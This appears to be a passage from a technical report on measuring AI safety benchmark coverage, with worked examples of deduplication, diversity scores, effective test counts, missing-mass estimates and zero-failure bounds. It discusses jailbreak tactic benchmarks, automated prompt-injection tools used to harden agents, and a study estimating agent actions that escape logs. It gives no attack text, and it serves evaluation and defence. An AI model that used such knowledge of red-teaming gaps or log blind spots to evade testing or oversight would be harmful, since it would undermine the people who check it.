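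The judge is a serious weakness. On responses labeled by people, it missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses. At that false-alarm rate on the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would get an unsafe rate of 37.9%, about twice the average that Maple and colleagues report under attack. The judge's error rates must therefore be different on the benchmark's responses, and they may also differ between plain and transformed prompts. If the judge raises more false alarms about the odd-looking responses that attacks produce, part of the resilience gap comes from the judge. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

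### Keeping the tactics secret

MLCommons publishes its list of tactics but not the specific attacks it uses. For version 0.5, it also withheld the names of the papers the attacks came from. MLCommons says it does this to preserve the benchmark's integrity, since developers could train their models on known attacks, and to avoid helping people misuse them.

The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking tactic coverage. Version 1.0 includes at least one attack from each of the eight categories, but the attack that Maple and colleagues excluded was the only one in "content framing and deception". That leaves 11 attacks in seven of the eight categories (88%). Those 11 attacks could cover between seven (41%) and 11 (65%) of the 17 mechanisms. Readers can't narrow that range without knowing which mechanism each attack belongs to, and they can't check whether MLCommons labeled the attacks correctly.

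The protection is also incomplete because the version 1.0 seeds come from AILuminate's practice set, which developers can obtain. A developer could therefore train a model on the underlying requests without seeing the attacks. MLCommons plans to switch to its hidden set in a later version.

Maple and colleagues offer authorized auditors and researchers controlled access to the full evidence, including the attacks, responses and human labels. So far, one of MLCommons' member organizations has used this access to review the attacks, which is useful but less independent than a review by an outsider. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* also invited researchers to submit their own attacks. Submissions can widen the benchmark's coverage, but they don't let contributors see what it already covers.

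MLCommons could resolve much of this by publishing the number of attacks for each of the 17 mechanisms, without naming the attacks, and having an outside auditor confirm the counts. Readers could then calculate coverage exactly. Developers would also learn which mechanisms the benchmark doesn't test, and some might neglect those. MLCommons could limit that risk by changing the selection with each release and publishing each version's counts only after testing the models.

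## Counting distinct tests instead of copies

A cell can hold fewer distinct tests than prompts. In the invented bank of four hazards and three tactics, the cell for fraud by multi-turn persuasion had 12 prompts, enough to meet a minimum of ten. If those 12 were rewordings of only four requests, the cell would fall short, and C(10) for the whole bank would drop from 58% to 50%. Someone has to check the prompts for rewordings to find out how many distinct tests a cell holds.

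### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short code from each prompt and look for codes that match. Near-duplicates take four steps:

1. **Turn each prompt into a vector.** An embedding model, a type of language model, converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.
2. **Compare pairs.** The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.
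3. **Choose a threshold.** Pairs above it count as near-duplicates.
4. **Merge groups.** The program keeps one prompt from each group of near-duplicates.

For vectors a and b, the second step computes

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries.

A bank of 520 prompts has 134,940 pairs to compare, and a bank of 100,000 has about five billion. To avoid comparing every pair, the data-preparation toolkit in *CuratorKIT* (2026) breaks each text into three-character fragments, condenses these into a fingerprint, and compares only texts whose fingerprints partly match. This takes little computation and finds light rewordings, but it can miss a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

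Publishers rarely mention how they merge similar prompts, though the method can change the number of distinct tests. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.92, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.80. With a threshold of 0.90, a program that links every matching pair puts all three in one group, which counts as one test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses a method that goes through the items in order and drops any that is too similar to one already kept. If A comes first, that method keeps A and C, which count as two tests. If B comes first, it keeps only B.

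The threshold matters even more, and it can't just be copied from another project. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which cleaned up a set of factual questions, settled on 0.77 and went from 3,095 questions to 2,871. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) checked pairs of programming problems at each level of similarity and found almost no duplicates below 0.35 and a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. Because projects use different embedding models and different kinds of text, two prompts with a similarity of 0.8 may be the same question in one project but only share a general subject in another. The sound approach is to have people label a sample of pairs from the bank itself and set the threshold from their answers.

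A low threshold also has a drawback. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compared two methods on the same set of prompts. The embedding method discarded 14.7% of the prompts, and a method based on text fingerprints discarded 6.8%. The embedding method also left more near-duplicates and lost more from rare subject areas (11.6% against 3.9%). Other settings might have reversed the result, but losses from rare subject areas matter when measuring coverage because losing a prompt has more effect on a cell that holds only a few.

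No similarity threshold fully defines what counts as a duplicate. The original set behind *SimpleQA Verified* had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Each has its own answer, so none is strictly a copy, but all 119 reveal little more about a model than five would. Conversely, a request and its Tamil translation mean the same thing, but an embedding model that handles Tamil poorly may place them far apart.

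### AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, applied this kind of check to AdvBench's 520 requests and HarmBench's 200 standard requests. They used MiniLM, a small embedding model, and tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one near-duplicate in the same set. The AdvBench figure at 0.90 and the HarmBench zeros follow from the number of prompts left after merging at 0.90.

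| Threshold | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.85 | about 89% | 16% |
| 0.90 | over 60% | 0% |
| 0.95 | over 45% | 0% |
| 0.99 | over 11% | 0% |

AdvBench is repetitive at any of these thresholds, and at 0.99 the matching prompts are almost word-for-word copies. Whether HarmBench counts as repetitive depends on the threshold. At 0.85, 32 of its 200 prompts have a near-duplicate, and at 0.90 none do.

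Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no accepted threshold, so they ran the same check on samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, matched in size to each safety set. At a threshold of 0.85, about 6% of the problems had a near-duplicate in the sample of 520, and 3.5% did in the sample of 200. Both safety sets had much higher rates. The sizes had to match because an item is more likely to have a near-duplicate in a larger sample, as the two GSM8K figures suggest. For the same reason, a duplication rate for a bank of 100,000 prompts can't be compared directly with one for a bank of 500.

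The comparison probably makes the mathematics problems look more varied than they are, though. A problem about sharing apples and one about filling buses may need the same division, but their vectors will differ because their nouns differ. The prompts in a safety set are mostly short commands about a few kinds of wrongdoing, which makes them more similar even when the requests differ. These effects might explain much of the gap for HarmBench (16% against 3.5%), but the gap for AdvBench is too wide for them to explain all of it.

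These percentages also don't show how many distinct tests there are. If 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts have a match, those 234 prompts could form 117 pairs or one large group. The number of prompts left after merging is more useful. At 0.90, Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of the 520, or 40%, and a publisher that pools AdvBench with other sets should use that count.

### Measures of diversity

Deduplication labels each pair of prompts as duplicates or not. Diversity measures are meant to summarize how varied the whole bank is, and a publisher can compute most of them without choosing a threshold.

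The simplest compares words. Distinct-n looks at sequences of n words in a row:

distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (number of all n-word sequences)

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a bank divided by the total number of two-word sequences, so a bank in which none repeats scores 1. It is quick to compute but easy to raise without testing anything new. Adding a translation of every prompt, for example, would introduce thousands of new sequences without adding a new request. Distinct-2 also tends to fall as a bank grows, because common phrases recur, so a large bank can score lower than a small one of the same quality.

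Average distance uses the vectors instead:

average distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of prompts

The average distance between prompts captures some of the meaning that word counts miss, but it barely distinguishes a fairly varied bank from a very varied one. If a bank has k equally common kinds of prompt that have nothing in common, the average distance is about 1 − 1/k, so going from 10 kinds to 100 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.99.

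Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem by borrowing from ecology, where researchers convert the mix of species in a habitat into an "effective number" of species. They put the similarities between all n prompts in a table K, with n rows and n columns, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result, which summarize its structure, add up to 1. Then

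Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If all the prompts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two prompts have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The table shows both vector measures for four invented banks of 1,000 prompts, in which prompts of the same kind are identical and prompts of different kinds are completely dissimilar.

| Bank | Average distance | Vendi score |
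|---|---:|---:|
| 2 kinds, 500 prompts each | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 kinds, 100 prompts each | 0.90 | 10 |
| 100 kinds, 10 prompts each | 0.99 | 100 |
| 10 kinds, one with 910 prompts and nine with 10 each | 0.17 | 1.6 |

The last row shows how the Vendi score differs from coverage. That bank has at least ten prompts of every kind, so C(10) on a list of the ten kinds is 100%, but its Vendi score is only 1.6 because one kind dominates. (Its prompts are copies, so it would fail a stricter count.) A publisher could raise the score by deleting prompts of the common kind, without testing any kind better.

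The score also has several versions, described in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which give more or less weight to rare kinds. For the last bank in the table, the version that counts kinds gives 10, and the version of order 2, which emphasizes common kinds, gives 1.2. The choice also matters with real data. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs, gives the effective number of distinct designs among 73 sites as 12, 8 or 6, depending on the measure. A Vendi score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is published with its version and embedding model.

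Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They distinguished three meanings of diversity, namely variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). For each, they built series of five datasets in which only that property increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Six measures did so almost perfectly for all three properties on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. They advise against average distance, although it is the most common choice. Graph entropy, which is based on a network of the items, did best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score next.

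No measure responded to just one of the three properties, so readers can't tell from a rise in a bank's score whether the publisher added new kinds of prompt or just evened out the old ones. Changing the embedding model also changed how well some measures performed. All of these measures depend only on the bank's contents. A bank with no prompts about biological weapons could score very well, and so could a bank of random gibberish. Diversity scores can help a publisher notice that a bank has become repetitive, but they can't replace a target list or a check that the prompts are valid.

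### Six clusters from five benchmarks

A program can also sort the prompts into clusters to show which clusters each bank fills. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, did this for AILuminate and four other safety benchmarks: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and one from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed 8,175 prompts, or 1,635 from each benchmark. They converted the prompts into vectors, flattened these into a two-dimensional map, and used a standard algorithm to divide the map into clusters. A language model then read a few prompts from each cluster and gave the cluster a name.

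They settled on six clusters, with themes such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The benchmarks covered these clusters unevenly, with Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer who ran only one of the two would test one of those harms in detail and the other only lightly, which isn't obvious from the benchmarks' names or sizes.

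To judge how well separated the clusters are, Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / (larger of a and b)

The average can range from −1 to 1, and theirs was 0.470. A prompt with that score is a little over half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster, so the clusters are visible on a map but not sharply separated.

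Bennion and colleagues conclude that safety prompts naturally fall into six categories, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. One standard method for choosing the number of clusters gave five and another gave six, and they chose six partly because an existing list of harms had led them to expect more. They also tried two embedding models, two ways of flattening the vectors and two measures of distance, and kept a combination with one of the highest silhouette scores. This is a reasonable way to get a clear map, but the score therefore describes one of the clearest maps they tried. They calculated sample sizes at a confidence level of 85% instead of the usual 95% so that they could include smaller benchmarks.

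The finding about emphasis is more useful, but Bennion and colleagues list prompt length as a possible confounder. The two benchmarks that stood out also have the longest prompts, typically over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Some of the apparent difference in subject could therefore be a difference in style. Reading a random sample from each cluster would help to separate the two.

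A buyer also can't learn much about gaps from six clusters. AILuminate alone has 12 hazard categories, so some clusters must combine harms that it lists separately. A bank could have prompts in all six clusters and still have none on defamation, for example.

### More attacks, weaker protection

Repetition also matters when a developer uses a bank to make a system safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated tools that search for prompt injections. Developers run these tools against an agent, collect the attacks that work, and retrain the agent to resist them. One would expect a tool that finds more attacks to produce a safer agent.

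He and colleagues ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. They report the worst of the three results. The copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 47.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one in 27.5%.

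They repeated the comparison with a second small model, Llama-8B, and with a second retraining method, which has the model imitate correct behavior instead of rewarding it for success. They also built their own tool, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
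| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but its collection gave weaker protection in three of the four rows. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. Even a gap as large as the one between 19 and 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results came from separate samples of 40. The tasks were also hard, because He and colleagues chose them from those in which simpler attacks had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B. The rates are useful for comparing agents on known weak spots but are little help in estimating how often an ordinary agent would be hijacked.

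According to He and colleagues, each tool found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them, so the model learned nothing new from most of the extra attacks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these work on the text, not on the trick behind it. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Word overlap and vector distance are weak measures in practice because a program rewarded for a higher score finds the easiest way to raise it.

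PIPETTE-Red tries to reward new tricks directly. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the tool maintains a list of the methods found so far. The extra reward for an attack is then

extra reward = success (1 or 0) × (1 − how fully the listed methods explain the attack)

A reworded attack gets almost no credit, because the list already covers it. Of the three tools, this one collected the most attacks on both models (8,299 against Qwen3-4B) and gave the best protection in every row. So a large collection is not a problem unless it is mostly repetition.

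The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The collections differ in size and in how the tools sampled attacks, as well as in variety. A language model judged how well the listed methods explain an attack, and nobody compared its judgments with people's. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown low variety is the only cause. The study is also about training rather than testing. Still, a bank made from PISmith's 7,132 attacks would contain the same repetition, and a vendor could truthfully advertise every one as a proven attack.

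### The effective number of tests

Deduplication and diversity scores work from the text of the prompts. Once a tester has results, they can discount copies more directly by estimating how much related prompts add to what is known about the system's failure rate.

Suppose n prompts come in groups of m, each group consisting of a seed and its variants. Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with variance v. Two results from the same group have correlation r, and results from different groups are unrelated. The measured failure rate is the average of the n results. Its variance has one part for the results themselves and another for the n(m − 1) ordered pairs within groups, each of which contributes r × v:

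variance of the rate = [n × v + n(m − 1) × r × v] / n² = (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

With independent prompts, the variance would be v divided by the number of prompts. The number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is therefore

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have long used this correction for interviews with people from the same household or town. They call the denominator the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish in 1965. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the correction to red-team prompts made from templates and paraphrases.

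If a bank of 10,000 prompts contains 20 variants of each of 500 seeds (counting the seed's own wording as one) and r is 0.6, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4. The effective number is then 10,000 / 12.4, or about 806. If the system fails on 10% of the prompts, the correct 95% margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points, whereas treating the prompts as independent gives about 0.6.

| Seeds | Variants per seed | Prompts | Effective number (r = 0.6) |
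|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 735 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 806 |
| 500 | 40 | 20,000 | 820 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,613 |

The first few variants of each seed add a fair number of effective tests, but the next 10,000 prompts add only about 13 if they are all variants of the same seeds. The number of effective tests can't exceed 500 / 0.6, or about 833, however many variants the publisher adds, but adding 500 new seeds would double that limit.

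Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with r = 0.1 leave an effective number that is 29% of the total. Repeated runs of the same prompt also form groups. In another of Kaur's examples, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts when it tested Claude 2, an early model. That made 1,640 responses, but the effective number could be anywhere from 328 to 1,640, and the published figures aren't enough to narrow it down.

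The value of r has to be estimated from results, and it depends on both the bank and the system being tested. If a system always treats a request the same way however it is worded, r is 1 and the 10,000 prompts count as 500 distinct tests. If its responses depend mostly on wording, r is close to 0 and the same prompts count as nearly 10,000. A publisher therefore can't give one effective number for a bank, but it can give the number of seeds, which is the effective number in the worst case. Testers who have their own results can skip r and use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions, including one question translated into many languages. With this method, the margin of error is calculated directly from how much the results vary between groups.

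Two of the formula's assumptions tend to make the effective number too high. It treats different seeds as unrelated, but AdvBench shows that supposedly separate requests can be near-duplicates. It also ignores correlations across groups. In SORRY-Bench, for example, a system that can't handle one encoding may fail on all 440 seeds in that form. Kaur adds that the effective number is only an approximation when a tester uses it in formulas meant for independent trials, and recommends a model that includes the correlation. If a run has no failures, it provides no estimate of r, and the tester has to assume a value.

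The effective number of 806 tests applies only to estimates of a failure rate. In a coverage claim, the example bank still counts as 500 seeds.

### What variants are good for

Variants are still useful because they are the only way to measure how much wording matters. Golchin and Wetter argue that one prompt from each group of near-duplicates is enough, because a model's refusal or response to it shows how the model handles that intent. That would be true if models handled every wording of an intent the same way, but SORRY-Bench showed that they often don't.

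Suppose two systems each fail on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts.

| System | Failure rate | Seeds with at least one failure | Seeds that fail in every variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10% | 50 of 500 | 50 |
| Second | 10% | 500 of 500 | 0 |

The first system never refuses 50 of the requests, and its developer can look at what they have in common. Anyone can get the second system to comply with any request by rephrasing it up to 20 times. A bank with one prompt per seed would probably give about the same failure rate for both. Kaur recommends reporting consistency across variants next to the main result, and the third column is a simple way to do that.

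Deliberate variants are much better for checking consistency than accidental near-duplicates, because the publisher knows what changed. Two AdvBench prompts that happen to be 95% similar may differ in several small ways, including what they ask for. If every prompt is labeled with its seed and what changed, a program can use the same file to measure coverage by counting seeds and to check consistency by comparing variants.

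## Estimating what a bank has missed

Counting seeds shows how well a bank fills the cells on its list, but not which kinds of failure nobody thought to list. Ecologists surveying a forest have the same problem with species they have never found, so they look at how often they have seen the species they did find. If nearly every insect in their traps belongs to a species they have caught many times, they have probably missed little. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others they haven't caught.

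Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this reasoning to software testing, with test inputs in place of insects and program behaviors in place of species. For a prompt bank, each finding (one recorded failure of the system under test) corresponds to an insect, and each kind of failure corresponds to a species. Someone therefore has to sort the findings into kinds before estimating anything.

### Kinds seen only once

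Suppose a group of testers has 7,000 findings of 300 kinds. Seventy kinds appeared exactly once and 35 exactly twice. The missing mass is the probability that the next finding from the same source will be of a kind not yet seen. The usual estimate carries the names of I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of findings) = 70 / 7,000 = 1%

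This works because any of the 7,000 findings could have arrived last. The last one would have been the first of its kind only if no other finding shared its kind, which is true of 70 of them.

A second estimate, Chao1, gives the total number of kinds. If S kinds have appeared in n findings, f1 of them once and f2 of them twice, then

total kinds ≈ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f1² / (2 × f2) = 300 + 70² / (2 × 35) ≈ 370

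The number of kinds seen twice matters because, as testing goes on, rare kinds that were seen once are seen again. If only seven kinds had been seen twice, the testers would have barely started finding the rare ones, and the estimate would be 650. Chao1 estimates the smallest number of missing kinds that fits the data, so the share found is an upper limit, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) points out when applying Chao1 to collections of music. Here, the testers have found at most about 81% of the kinds.

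So the same findings suggest that the testers have missed 1% of failures by frequency but at least 19% of the kinds of failure. Both figures can be true because the missing kinds are rare, each appearing on average about once in 7,000 findings. The 1% is more useful for estimating how often a familiar sort of user will run into an untested failure, while the 70 missing kinds matter more to someone worried about a rare catastrophe. Neither figure measures how severe the missing kinds are.

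The 1% is also calculated per failure, not per prompt. If the testers needed 350,000 prompts to get 7,000 failures, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure is 70 / 350,000, or 0.02%. Böhme counts all inputs in this way. A publisher could quote either number, and the smaller one makes the bank look more complete.

A kind that has appeared only once is barely tested, so a publisher might want to count it as missing too. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to estimate the total probability of cases with less than a minimum amount of data, much as C(k) requires k prompts per cell. In the invented case, kinds seen once make up roughly 2 × 35 / 7,000, or another 1%, of future findings, so with a minimum of two findings per kind, the blind spot is about 2%.

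### How far off the 1% could be

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give an error bound that holds for any mix of common and rare kinds, as long as the findings are independent draws from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For 7,000 findings and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this bound allows an error of about 6.1 percentage points. The true missing mass could therefore be as high as about 7%. Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point would take roughly 257,000 findings.

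The typical error is much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derived the expected squared error of the Good–Turing estimate. For the invented case, their formula gives a typical error of about 0.17 percentage points, and the least favorable mix of kinds would raise it to about 0.94. A publisher could reasonably report the estimate as 1% with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, but should not call that a guarantee.

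Researchers already use these estimates on language models, though mostly for other purposes. Kalai and Vempala used Good–Turing to study invented facts. A follow-up paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model could state but has not yet stated. It uses a smoothed estimator because the basic one varies too much from sample to sample.

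Estimates from small samples are especially unreliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) asked a model one question 15 times and estimated how many other meanings its answers could have. Chao1 and a similar method estimated too many. An estimate based on 15 findings in a hazard category would be similarly unreliable.

### Discovery curves

Testers can also plot the number of kinds found against the number of findings. The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as new kinds become harder to find. Ecologists have a formula for extending the curve. In the invented case, it predicts about 44 new kinds from the next 7,000 findings and about 16 from the 7,000 after that. Ecologists normally advise against extending the curve beyond twice the original sample, so the second prediction is doubtful.

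Böhme tested such predictions with a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to software to make it crash. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through the code, including 447 seen only once and 70 seen twice, so Chao1 gives a total of about 6,370. After a day the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore nearly a thousand too high, and the one-day estimate was too low.

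One likely reason is that this fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that worked, so what it finds next depends on what it has already found. Sudden breakthroughs also make the predictions less accurate. Ten minutes into the same test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted it would reach 71.7% five minutes later. It actually reached 83.3%. From one hour onward, the predictions were all within a percentage point of the actual figures.

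Human red teams adapt in much the same way. Their curve could stay flat for weeks, then jump when someone thinks of a new attack tactic. A flat curve is good evidence that the current methods have run out of new findings, but weak evidence that other methods would find nothing.

Published work on language model errors rarely includes such curves. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three lists of error types and notes that each gives only a final count. One list has 17 categories from at least 10,000 failures, and another has 15 to 20 from about 300,000. Perhaps there are only about 20 kinds of error, but it seems at least as likely that people stop adding categories when a list reaches a length that is convenient to read. A publisher with labeled findings can check by shuffling them and counting the kinds of error in the first thousand, the first two thousand and so on.

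### Two teams and their overlap

Capture and recapture works without knowing how often each kind of failure came up. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With a prompt bank, two teams can search separately for kinds of failure. Suppose one team finds 60 kinds, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists.

The second team's list works as a test of the first team, which found 20 of those 50 kinds, or 40%. If the 50 are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first team's 60 kinds are 40% of the total:

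total kinds ≈ (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 kinds, or 60% of the estimated total. The estimate is uncertain because the overlap is small. A standard version of the estimate that corrects for small counts gives 147 kinds, with a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 185, so the teams may have found anywhere from half to four-fifths of the kinds.

The estimate depends on the teams being independent, and they seldom are. Suppose there are 300 kinds, but both teams learned from the same course and use the same attack tool, which can reveal only 150 of them. They could still find 60 and 50 with 20 in common. The estimate would again be 150, although together they had found only 30% of the kinds. Shared habits usually push the estimate down and make coverage look better than it is. Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If one team took fraud and the other took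 self-harm, the overlap might be two kinds, and the estimate would be 1,500.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how large this bias can be and how hard it is to notice. The study used overlapping logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents had escaped every log, in a setup where the true number was known. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the relays behind two of the logs at the same time, so both tended to miss the same actions. With only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, a different kind of evidence, raised that to 269. (Theodoro set aside another 23 runs because of problems with the recordings. Counting them all as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

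Even three lists didn't always give a reliable estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the third record couldn't capture. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the result showed no sign of the problem. For a prompt bank, this is a reason to choose teams with different tools and backgrounds and to publish how they worked. A social worker and a security engineer would probably be more informative about what the bank has missed than two security engineers.

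Another error comes from inconsistent naming, which inflates the estimate. If the two teams gave different names to five of their 20 shared kinds, the overlap would fall to 15 and the estimate would rise from 150 to 200. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on cross-references in computer-checked mathematics, describes the same problem in wildlife surveys, where a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that never turns up again and so inflates the population estimate.

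### What zero failures proves

A test that finds no failures has nothing to sort into kinds, but it still limits how often the system can be failing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. If 1,000 prompts in a hazard category produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A system that fails at that rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts.

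AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. Ghosh and colleagues report that the benchmark grades each hazard by the same method as the whole, and that the official set has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so the threshold allows one violation per hazard. However, one violation in 1,000 prompts rules out only true rates above about 0.47%, and finding no violations rules out only rates above 0.3%. A system with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the threshold, would earn the grade about 41% of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is 0.1% or less would take about 3,000 prompts per hazard with no violations.

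The overall grade has a firmer basis because it uses all 12,000 prompts. The threshold allows up to 12 violations. At 95% confidence, a result of 12 would rule out rates above about 0.16%, and six or fewer would support the 0.1% claim. All these limits assume that the prompts are independent, and they would be weaker if any prompts were variants of the same seed.

If a judge misses a fifth of violations, 1,000 prompts with no flagged responses rule out only violation rates above about 0.37%. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's judge to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to more false alarms. That makes a clean result more convincing but harder to get. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a perfectly safe system would have about ten flagged responses per 1,000 and fall short of the top grade. Ghosh and colleagues name the choice of prompts as another source of error, but their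 published error bands cover only the judge's errors.

Kaur shows that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. If a system answers 520 prompts without failing, the odds favoring a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds favoring 0.05% over 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A system that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

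Kaur also warns against counting an expert's attempts as separate prompts. If an attacker sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last response, that is one trial. One such trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, an attack campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary bank that produce no failures, when those prompts are used to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But testers need to know the 90% figure, which means first trying the campaign on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate.

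### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Companies that serve billions of prompts can't test at that scale. If each prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, a test of 1,000 prompts will find none 99% of the time, but a million prompts will produce about ten.

Recording only a pass or fail for each prompt discards information that could help estimate what a bank has missed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each of its prompts 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. A single run disagreed with the majority result for about 7.5% of the prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability that each prompt produces a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. They then studied how the highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise as the set gets larger.

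They found a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−g)

where c and g come from fitting the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. The table applies this to an invented test of 1,000 prompts.

| Prompts | Harmful-response probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Top 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
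| Top 0.01% | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, each tenfold increase in prompts cuts the logarithm by a third. The most dangerous prompt in the test would almost never cause harm, but the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would cause harm about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on older Claude models, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts of the risk from the single most dangerous prompt, based on tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of likely problems, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision.

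The method forecasts how often a known kind of failure will occur, but it can't reveal new kinds. It also assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues used a model to write all their prompts and did not study attackers who adapt. One new attack tactic could produce a prompt far more dangerous than the pattern predicts.

### When the assumptions fail

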